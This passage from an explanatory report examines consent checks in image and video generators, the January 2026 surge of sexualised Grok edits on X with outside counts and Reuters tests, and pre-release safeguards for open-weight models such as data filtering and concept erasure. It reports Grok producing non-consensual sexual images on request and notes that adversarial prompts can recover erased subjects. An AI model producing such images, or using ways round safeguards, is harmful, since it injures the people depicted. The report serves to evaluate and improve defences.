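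Some places restrict this kind of collection by law. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they scan people's faces, and lets people sue companies that don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that act over software that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, and the AI Act bans systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. A small list of politicians, or a check that immediately discards the vectors of people who don't match, is easier to defend than a permanent archive. But even a protective list has a drawback, because people who don't want a company to use their faces must first give it images of them.

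### When the person has agreed

A face match shows who is probably in a picture, but the company needs other evidence to know whether that person consented. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer reported a block on a licensed artist and asked whether Google had a process for verifying a licence. The reply suggested contacting a sales representative or trying another forum.

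A similar filter blocked a company that wanted to make videos of its own staff. Ousmane_wodi wrote in *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1* that everyone shown had consented in writing. The person who replied on Google's forum doubted that there was a programme for switching off the block. Yet a 2025 version of Google Cloud's documentation for the video generator Veo mentions an allowlist of projects approved to make realistic pictures of prominent people. Google may have changed its policy, or the person who replied may not have known about the list. Either way, these customers couldn't find out how to prove that they had permission.

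Written contracts would be slow to check for ordinary users, and people can forge them. It is easier for a company to ask the depicted person directly.

### Registering a face

Sora, OpenAI's video app, was the best-known attempt to recognise real people and check their consent. At its launch in September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads of photorealistic images of people and tried to block videos of any real person who hadn't registered. Users who wanted to appear in videos scanned their faces to create a "cameo". iAfrica reports that OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after the company Cameo won a court case over the name.

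Sora users then decided who else could use their likeness. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), the app notified them when somebody used it, and they could delete the video. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that they could also see other people's unpublished drafts that showed them, and withdraw access at any time.

Meta's current system is similar. To set up "Your likeness", users take a selfie in the app and may add three more pictures and a voice recording. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* describes four levels of permission: only the user, mutual followers the user has approved one by one, all mutual followers, or everyone on Meta's AI apps. Other people can send a request, and Meta notifies users when somebody uses their likeness. This is much better than the opt-out in Muse Image.

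Taking the photograph in the app makes it harder to register someone else from a downloaded portrait. An impostor might still hold a picture up to the camera, so a well-designed system also has the user turn their head or read out random numbers. The software can then compare the live recording with any uploaded photographs. This compares one face with one other, so it avoids the many false alarms that come from searching a list. If the software misses a true match, the user can usually take another photograph.

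Registration protects people only if the company's other checks block unauthorised pictures of them. MacRumors reports that Sora users made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, although the app was supposed to block public figures who hadn't registered. OpenAI later issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union and talent agencies about stronger protections. Cranston's union and agency could complain for him, but an unknown person would have had to rely on the app's filter.

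When OpenAI later began to accept photographs of other people if the user said they had consented, it applied stricter limits to the resulting videos than to videos of registered characters. This was sensible, because a person's own registration is much better evidence of consent than a user's assurance.

In October 2025, YouTube opened its opt-in face-matching tool, called likeness detection, to members of its partner programme, which pays creators a share of advertising income. Creators enrol with an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then searches uploaded videos for that face and shows possible matches to the creator, who can ask for their removal. A fair number of false matches is acceptable because creators can see at once that a video shows someone else. In an image generator, the same mistake would block a picture of a different person.

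The tool covers only one website and can't find a video until someone has uploaded it. It also can't tell from the face alone whether a clip is a deepfake or a genuine interview. Generators could offer private people a similar register and block pictures of anyone on it, but false matches would increase as more people joined. If ten million people joined, software with one false match per 500 million comparisons would wrongly block about 2% of pictures of people who hadn't.

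### What a person has agreed to

A live photograph proves that someone was in front of the camera, but it can't show whether she was free to refuse. In the surveys, perpetrators most often targeted current or former partners. A controlling partner may know a woman's passcode, or may insist that she register and give him access. The employees in the marketing videos consented in writing, but their chief executive made the request, and some might have found it hard to say no.

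A company can still limit the damage by refusing sexual and degrading pictures even when the person appears to have consented. This restricts willing adults but leaves an abuser with less to gain. The company can also let people withdraw consent without alerting anyone. Meta does this only in part. It doesn't notify the creator when the person shown deletes a draft, but it does when she deletes a public video. That notice could put a woman who is afraid of her former partner at risk, even though telling creators what happened to their work is ordinarily a courtesy.

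Consent can also depend on what an image or video shows, not only on who makes it. A man may be glad to let his friends put him on the Moon but object to a video in which he praises a political party. Meta's settings mainly control who may use a likeness, while its general rules cover the subject matter. Sora also let users set preferences for how their character appeared, such as always wearing a fedora, and by 2026 OpenAI offered a stricter mode that limited major changes to their appearance and embarrassing situations. Software will sometimes misjudge what embarrasses a particular person, so the right to see and delete drafts remains important.

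A group picture needs permission from everyone in it. Meta lets users add up to two people to a new picture, which keeps the number of permissions manageable. An office portrait of 20 colleagues would need 20 registered faces, and most offices would probably switch to a product that doesn't require permission.

### Withdrawal, and what became of Sora

People can change their minds about consent, especially after a relationship ends. Meta lets users change their permissions at any time, and blocking or unfollowing someone stops that person from making new pictures of them, but the old pictures stay up. Even when a user deletes her likeness, existing videos remain visible until she deletes them in a separate menu.

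Meta has a reason not to delete everything automatically, since a video may include other people or much of the creator's work, and harmless pictures would be lost too. But someone who deletes her likeness would reasonably expect the pictures to disappear. Meta could ask her then whether to delete them all.

OpenAI closed Sora for all its users. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a great deal of computing power. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the developer interface. OpenAI said it would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final period for exporting it. Neither reason for the closure suggests that the consent system had failed, so the closure isn't evidence against registering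 faces.

Sora may return in another form. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported the plan in October. According to a Chinese summary, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating to hand the product to a start-up that would turn it into a tool for film professionals. The two companies hadn't agreed terms, and it wasn't clear whether the start-up would get the model's parameters. If it also received the registered faces, it should ask the people registered for consent again, because someone who let friends put her in joke videos in 2025 didn't agree to appear in another company's films.

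OpenAI can delete the faces and videos on its own servers, but it encouraged users to export what they had made, and those exports may show other people who gave permission only within the app. The same is true of pictures saved from Meta's apps. A person who withdraws consent can stop the company from making new pictures of her, but she has to track down the saved copies herself.

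## Grok on X and outside tests of hosted generators

When Sora launched, OpenAI tried to block videos of anyone who hadn't registered their face. But three months later, on 24 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social network X could edit pictures on the site with Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI (now SpaceXSI). According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, they could edit pictures without the permission or knowledge of whoever posted them.

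Grok has a public account on X. Users could reply to a post containing a photograph, mention the account and describe a change, and the account would publicly post the altered picture. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* dates the first sexual misuse of the account to the summer of 2025. In the last days of December, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, or to put them in sexual poses.

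On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Musk's post probably helped spread the trend, but the editing feature was only a week old and might have become popular anyway.

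### Counting the images

Grok's pictures were public, so outsiders could count them. Three groups did so by collecting a large set of images and sorting them with AI models.

Conger and colleagues examined 525,000 images from the first week of January. They used one model to find images of women and another to classify whether those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected another 20,000 without filtering for content. Bouchaud confirmed the model's proportions by looking through 100 of them.

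| Who counted | Dates | What counted | Share of all images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic people in revealing clothing (including swimwear) or sexual situations | 65% | About 3 million |

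The shares differ mainly because the sources used different definitions. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with scantily dressed people showed women. Those images of women made up 43% of the whole sample, close to the newspaper's 41%. The CCDH also counted men and children, and its definition would include an ordinary picture of someone at the beach.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of the account's posts on 5 and 6 January and estimated that a still higher share of Grok's images, 85%, were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Yet Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 such images an hour, compared with more than 11,000 an hour based on the CCDH's total. Her count may be lower because she captured only some of the account's posts.

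The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled that up to 3,002,712, using the account's total output of about 4.6 million. With a random sample that large, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images of children is much less certain because it is scaled up from only 101 images that appeared to show children. Chance alone could put that figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. An AI tool sorted the images, and its mistakes, particularly about age, could widen both ranges.

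Bouchaud found fewer images of children. A manual check of the pictures that the model had labelled as showing someone aged 18 or under found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. The two samples cover different days and the CCDH's definition was broader, so neither figure refutes the other. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates the CCDH's finding by writing that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the group sorted pictures by its own definition of "sexualised" without deciding which were illegal.

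None of the counts shows how many of the people depicted had consented. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the CCDH ignored the users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. Some users presumably asked for pictures of themselves.

Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok provides the best clue about consent. About 95% of the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post, which suggests that few people were editing their own photographs. But only about a quarter or somewhat more of the 50,000 posts asked for an image, and the 97.5% also includes people who were asking Grok a question. The person who posts a photograph also isn't always the person in it.

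Public figures appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's images. Most of the rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, so a filter for famous faces would have protected few of the people depicted.

Nobody has counted the victims, only the pictures. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's account produced more than 43,000 sexualised images within a day. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Grok's total includes still pictures of women in bikinis.

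### What xAI changed, and what testers found

At first the company mostly blamed its users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". An X spokesperson repeated this and added that the company removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards", but the chatbot generated the post, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew.

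On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited the image feature to paying users. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers kept making images at the same rate, the limit would have cut the total by more than three-quarters. It didn't restrict what subscribers could ask for, and WIRED found that Grok's website still generated explicit pictures for free.

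On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* notes that this applied to paying users too. On X itself, the measures seem to have worked fairly well. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The group counted finished images rather than requests, so some of the fall may have come from users who stopped asking. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

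The company also promised to block such pictures in places where they were illegal. The next day WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that Grok's separate app and website were still producing photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain. Even a working block would depend on the user's location, so someone in a country without a ban could still make these pictures of a woman in a country with one.

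AI Forensics then analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok. According to Euronews (2026), the analysis took place on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority contained nudity or sexual activity. People could therefore still make such material five days after the announcement. The analysis can't be used to estimate how often Grok refused, because AI Forensics doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, and people may choose to share the ones that worked.

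Reuters measured refusals more directly. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked it to show the person in a sexual or humiliating way. They said that the person had not agreed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a longer version of the story, gives the results:

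| When | Attempts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

With so few attempts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade someone. Only seven of the 98 attempts produced a message that the request was inappropriate. The other failures included error messages and pictures of somebody else, so some may not have been refusals.

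The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled the most explicit requests, though the reports from mid-January suggest that it often carried those out too. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't answer detailed questions or explain what, if anything, it had changed between the two rounds.

### The same requests to other companies

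Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. This is the most useful comparison available because it suggests that the requests were not unusually hard to recognise, which could otherwise have explained Grok's high failure rate.

The rivals may still fail on some requests. The story doesn't give the number of requests each one received, and even if each received all 98, a system that failed 3% of the time could have passed by luck. The reporters also stated that the person had not consented, which makes a request easy to refuse. Someone who wants such a picture will usually leave that out, and the Google and OpenAI systems that Yang and colleagues tested reacted mainly to an instruction's wording.

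The products have also changed since January. Meta launched Muse Image in July, and OpenAI has replaced its image generator twice. Hoag and colleagues tested more companies, but with requests for famous names, not sexual edits of private people. A generator that refuses to draw a film star may still undress a colleague, or the reverse, so those results can't replace tests of such edits.

Researchers also can't sample what people make privately with ChatGPT or Gemini the way they could with Grok's public replies, which must account for some of the difference in recorded abuse. The Reuters test avoids this problem because the reporters made every request themselves, and it still found a very large difference.

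### Why it happened

The company's terms already forbade pornographic depictions of real people, but a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't pornographic in the ordinary sense, so many of the images in these counts may not have broken that rule. X closed the gap only on 14 January. The written rule was clear enough about nudity, but Grok's app and website still produced images that violated it.

The bigger failure was in the checks. AI Forensics stresses that users didn't have to get around any safeguard, because plain requests worked. A system that looked at the photograph and the instruction together should have caught many of these requests, as the rivals' systems did. The rapid fall in the number of these pictures on X in January also suggests that the company could have blocked most of them earlier. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents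 reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle.

Joining the generator to a social network made the damage much worse. It gave users a ready supply of other people's photographs and put the results in front of an audience, often directly under the victim's own post. Each picture also showed other users what they could ask for. With a separate chatbot, someone has to find a photograph, upload it and then choose to share the result. But Grok's app and website made more explicit pictures than the account on X did, so separating the generator from X would not have fixed its checks.

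Because of the connection, X also knew which account had posted a photograph and which account wanted to change it, information that most generators lack. It could have let people edit only the photographs they had posted themselves, or asked the original poster first. Going by Bouchaud's figures, that would have stopped nearly all requests made in replies. It would also have stopped a lot of harmless jokes, and it wouldn't have helped someone whose former partner had posted the photograph. Still, it would have been a simple check on consent that needed no face recognition.

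Taking the pictures down did not solve the problem. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X. Engadget reports that even when X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct URL could still view it.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It is still investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, protected British users from it and removed it quickly. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that in February Ofcom announced its own tests of Grok on X, using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control.

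In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that users who hadn't completed an age check could sometimes see pornography, and X had fixed this. Ofcom had not yet issued even a provisional decision against X, but promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The Reuters tests are too old to show whether those restrictions work.

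Ofcom could investigate the spread of images on X but not their creation by the standalone Grok, where testers had found the most explicit ones. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, Britain's Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what a search service finds, but generally not a picture that a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom was considering a narrower case about whether xAI checks the ages of people who can see pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, can look at both products, and it opened an investigation into whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards.

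The European Commission opened an inquiry on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The inquiry was still pending at the beginning of December. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X had to include it in the reports. Her argument seems right for the Grok account on X, which posts directly into the network, but it is harder to make for the separate app and website, which AI Forensics considers outside the act.

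A separate EU ban on making such images with AI took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones.

French authorities and California's attorney general also opened investigations in January. Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster, blocking Grok within about two weeks of the surge. A block also cuts off people who were using Grok to answer questions, but it doesn't depend on the company's cooperation.

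Some of the people shown have gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over pictures Grok made of her. She says one was based on a photograph taken when she was 14. The company sued her in return, alleging that she broke its terms of service. In later complaints, other plaintiffs accuse xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails" and of training Grok on child abuse images. These are allegations, though the rivals' refusals in the Reuters test lend some support to the claim about guardrails.

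xAI's terms make users responsible for what they produce. The users who asked for these pictures do deserve much of the blame, but xAI's model made each picture and, on X, the company's own account published it.

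## Safeguards built into open-weight models before release

xAI could tighten Grok's checks in the middle of a scandal because Grok runs on the company's servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, since anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using their copy. It has to put its safeguards in place before release. It can remove pictures from the training data, alter the finished model so that it no longer draws certain subjects, supply a filter with the code, test the model, and set conditions in a licence.

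An open-weight model with no external checks will usually attempt whatever the user asks for. Yang and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit on their own computers and gave it the same 5,940 requests they gave Google's and OpenAI's systems. It returned a picture every time. Alibaba's hosted service, which builds on the same model, blocked only 7.2% of the harmful instructions, while the Google and OpenAI systems each blocked more than 80%. But the researchers recorded only whether a picture came back, not whether it was harmful. Safeguards inside an open-weight model mostly make it bad at drawing forbidden pictures rather than making it refuse, so this test couldn't detect them.

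### Filtering the training data

A model has difficulty generating what is missing from its training data, so a developer can start by removing nude pictures from that data. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after training the first version on weakly filtered pictures from the web. The retraining took 150,000 hours of processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023).

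They gave both versions 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on version 2.1, for which Stability AI had used a milder filter. They counted 586 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for version 1.4. Just over half of those 743 were armpits, bellies and feet, so the totals are a poor measure of explicit content. Detections of female breasts and genitals fell by about a third, from 284 to 186.

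People who wanted sexual pictures avoided the filtered 2.x versions of Stable Diffusion. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of Civitai, a website where users share models and pictures. Three sexual search terms returned at least 179,345 results for the 1.x versions and 128 for the 2.x versions. The site also had 37,075 altered copies of 1.x tagged as sexual, and 186 of 2.x.

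Much of that 200-fold gap exists because 2.x was unpopular in general. Based on the ratios Kamachee and colleagues give, users had shared about 76,000 non-sexual altered copies of 1.x and only about 930 of 2.x, an 80-fold gap. Relative to non-sexual copies, sexual ones were about two and a half times as common for 1.x as for 2.x, which is a much smaller effect. But the filtering probably helped make 2.x unpopular. Users complained that it was poor at celebrities, artists' styles and nudity, and they could keep using the old version. Kamachee and colleagues believe Stability AI resumed training on sexual material for SDXL in 2023.

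It is hard to tell how much a filter reduces picture quality. Lu and colleagues used a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. Version 2.1 scored 14.87, slightly worse than version 1.4 at 14.04. But the score is an average over everyday scenes, so it could easily miss a decline in how well a model draws the human body. Gandikota and colleagues point out that retraining is so expensive that researchers can rarely establish which changes in the data caused which changes in the pictures.

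### Faces and bodies learned separately

Image models can combine things that never appeared together in their training data, such as a famous footballer and the surface of the Moon. A model trained on concert photographs of a singer and nude pictures of other people may therefore be able to generate nude images of the singer. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove either all nudity or the singer's face from the training data, because removing only the nude pictures of the singer would leave the model able to learn both.

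An earlier research team removed all people from its training data and couldn't get the resulting model to draw anyone. That prevents misuse, but it also prevents harmless uses, such as drawing someone for a birthday card. A developer could instead delete names from the captions, or keep the number of captioned pictures of each person below the few hundred that Verma and colleagues estimated early models needed to learn a likeness. The model could still draw invented people, but these steps would protect only against requests that rely on a name.

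Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a narrower filter. Child-safety groups recommend removing pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. The researchers compared more than 20 ways of detecting children. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a test sample but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. On a set of 2.3 million images, it removed 27%, although only about 7% showed children, and it still missed roughly 9,800 pictures of children.

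They then trained models from scratch with and without the filter. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. The filter made this picture harder to get, but at most 12 attempts were enough to produce one with high probability. Children generated by the filtered models looked at least six years older than those generated by the unfiltered models. The filtered models were also worse at drawing playgrounds and young women.

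Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering a subject out of the training data gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none, because anyone who has the parameters can train the model to produce the missing subject. They used glasses as a stand-in for nudity and tested models much smaller than commercial ones, so the figure of 12 attempts may not hold for nudity or for commercial models. Larger training sets probably make filtering less effective, since a filter that misses 6% of the pictures it targets leaves millions in a collection of billions.

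### Erasing a subject from the finished model

Concept erasure avoids the cost of retraining by altering a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject. The method of Gandikota and colleagues, called ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), needs only the subject's name and no photographs. At each step of generation, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove, and the prompt changes that prediction. ESD trains the model to make the opposite change when it receives the unwanted name:

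1. The developer copies the model and keeps the original fixed.
2. The copy starts to generate a picture of the unwanted subject and stops partway.
3. The original predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the subject's name as the prompt and once with no prompt.
4. The developer combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts the copy so that its own prediction for the name moves closer to that target.
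5. The developer repeats this with many unfinished pictures.

The target is:

ε′(xₜ, c, t) ← ε(xₜ, t) − η [ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

Here xₜ is the unfinished picture, t is the step it has reached (a higher t means more noise), and c is the text that names the subject. ε is the original model's noise prediction, which uses the prompt only where c appears in the parentheses, and ε′ is the copy's prediction. η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure, and the arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right side.

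Each prediction is a long list of numbers. Suppose one of them is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with a politician's name, so the name adds 0.2. With η = 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the name now pushes the picture away from the politician's face as strongly as it used to push towards it. With η = 0, the target would be 0.5, and the name would have no effect.

Stronger erasure removes more of the unwanted content but also makes the model worse at depicting other subjects. Gandikota and colleagues measured this by erasing nudity from a model and testing how well image-recognition software could identify ordinary objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, in its pictures.

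| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Drop in recognition of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Even at its mildest setting, erasure left 134 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 417 from the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 in the same test. It also required a tiny fraction of the computation that filtering did.

The developer also has to choose which parameters to adjust. Some layers connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Adjusting only those layers erases a subject when the user names it and does little harm to similar subjects. This suits a politician's name, though a description that leaves out the name may still produce the politician's face. Adjusting the other layers suppresses the subject however the user words the request, which suits nudity but also has side effects. *UnHype* (2026), which presents a newer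 method, shows that erasing nudity partly suppressed cosmetics in "nude" shades, naked mole rats and medical illustrations.

### A hundred celebrities at once

A developer who wanted to protect public figures would have to erase thousands of names from a model, and each erasure can interfere with the others. The usual test is much smaller. Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew recognisably and tried to erase 100 while preserving the other 100.

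The method, MACE, first alters the model so that the other words in a prompt no longer carry traces of the erased name. It then trains a small adapter for each celebrity to weaken the link between the name and the face, and merges the adapters into the model. The training concentrates on the later steps of generation. In the early steps, a portrait is a vague outline that could still become anyone, so changes there would also affect other people with the same first name, such as Bill Murray when the developer erases Bill Clinton.

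Face-recognition software identified the 100 targets in 96.48% of pictures before the erasure and in 4.31% afterwards. For the celebrities that Lu and colleagues wanted to keep, recognition fell from 93.88% to 84.56%. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* with their own method, OCE, and several others. Their setup was somewhat different, so their figures for MACE differ from Lu and colleagues' figures.

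| Method, erasing 100 celebrities | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.17% | 97.51% |
| ESD | 18.84% | 24.16% |
| UCE | 58.67% | 76.79% |
| RECE | 0.00% | 21.78% |
| MACE | 8.02% | 91.60% |
| SPEED | 5.21% | 92.67% |
| OCE | 3.44% | 94.42% |

RECE erased all 100 targets but also ruined the model's images of most other celebrities, so a developer has to check two measures: how well a method erases its targets and how well it preserves everyone else. OCE took only 4.3 seconds to process all 100 targets, compared with half an hour for MACE. OCE rotates the numbers in a layer together, which keeps the angles between them unchanged and disturbs other subjects less. Every method did worse on at least one of the two measures with 100 names than with ten, and Lu and colleagues warn that this decline could limit the erasure of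 thousands.

These scores can overstate how well a method works. *TEA* (2026) points out that a picture with no face counts as a successful erasure, and Lu and colleagues found that ESD often produced such pictures. A model that returns a landscape when asked for a politician has avoided showing the politician's likeness, but it no longer works for that name. Erasing one person can also change how the model draws others, because it draws all faces from shared knowledge. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that erasing Bruce Lee with an earlier method changed pictures of Tom Cruise about twice as much as pictures of Marilyn Monroe.

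The hundred-celebrity test also still uses a model from 2022. Researchers have adapted erasure to the newer Flux models, but *GEM* (2026) tested it on those models one celebrity at a time, with Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel. The tests mostly use prompts that simply name the person, and prompts designed to recover an erased subject succeed more often. In Sun and colleagues' tests with nudity, such prompts succeeded 38% to 39% of the time against UCE, and at most 1% of the time against a version of OCE that the team had trained to resist them.

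### When the user supplies the photograph

Erasing a name does not protect a private person, because the model has no link between her name and her face to remove. An editing model takes her face from the photograph that the user supplies. Users no longer need to train an adapter for this. According to its description, FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, can reproduce a character from reference pictures "without additional training". Erasing a celebrity's name also fails to protect her once somebody uploads her picture.

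A developer can still protect both women from non-consensual intimate imagery by suppressing nudity in images of anyone, because that safeguard doesn't depend on who they are. It also makes the model somewhat less useful to artists and medical illustrators. However, it doesn't prevent a realistic picture of a colleague taking a bribe, and no one can remove an image generator's ability to depict events that never happened without making it useless.

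### What recent developers did and tested

Black Forest Labs has published the most about its safeguards. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filtered nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data for its FLUX.2 models, then fine-tuned the models several times to resist requests for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse images. The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test successive versions with about 3,800 prompts, some of which included photographs to edit. Human reviewers judged whether the person in each result was undressed and still identifiable.

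The fine-tuning reduced the models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98%, and the five released models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This evidence is unusually relevant because the tests covered edits to photographs and counted identifiable people. But the company reports its results relative to other models and doesn't say what percentage of attempts succeeded. A 77% reduction also leaves nearly a quarter of the original vulnerabilities, and someone who runs the model at home can make unlimited attempts without an account that could be suspended.

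The tests also didn't measure whether the safeguards survive further training, though Black Forest Labs expects them to still make misuse harder afterward. Outsiders can't check the data filtering, since the European Open Source AI Index found no list of the training data for FLUX.2.

Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, describes similar steps: classifiers to remove sexual pictures from the training data, fine-tuning for safety, and tests by staff and outside experts. The company tested all its models for the ability to produce child abuse images, using prompts for adult nudity as an indicator, and found problems in none. It reports this result by model, not by attempt, and gives no equivalent result for NCII of adults.

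Alibaba has said less about its safeguards. Its *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes data filtering as part of an effort to improve how the model renders text. For its open-weight video model, Wan 2.1, Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had scored and filtered all the training data for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues found that the Wan models accounted for 40% of the search results for open video models in three sexual forums on Reddit, but only 16% in three general ones. The filter apparently had little effect, although sexual content in general is only a rough indicator of NCII.

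Kamachee and colleagues also looked at what the developers of ten popular open-weight video models had published about their safeguards. None of the developers mentioned testing how a model behaves after someone fine-tunes it for harmful purposes, although people often misuse these models in that form.

### Filters and licences that users can ignore

Many developers supply a filter that blocks sexual pictures, as Stability AI did with the first Stable Diffusion. Users can switch it off, so it won't stop someone who wants a nude picture of a former partner. The filter is more useful to responsible businesses that build websites on open-weight models, and those websites serve many people who would never run a model themselves. Black Forest Labs' licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires users to apply filters or review pictures by hand, and the company may check known operators at random.

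A licence also gives the developer grounds to demand that a website stop misusing its model. It has much less effect on individuals, whom the developer usually can't identify. Black Forest Labs' official page, *FLUX.2-dev*, requires users to share contact information and accept the terms before they can download the model. Unsloth's page, *FLUX.2 dev*, offers an identical copy under the same terms without requiring either step.

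Some licences don't restrict misuse at all. Alibaba released Qwen-Image under one of these, the standard software licence Apache 2.0 (Willison, 2025), and Black Forest Labs chose the same licence for its two smallest FLUX.2 models. Five of the ten video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined had licences that mentioned NCII. One of the five, Stable Video Diffusion, was still almost twice as prominent in the sexual forums as in the general ones.

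### Whether to release the parameters

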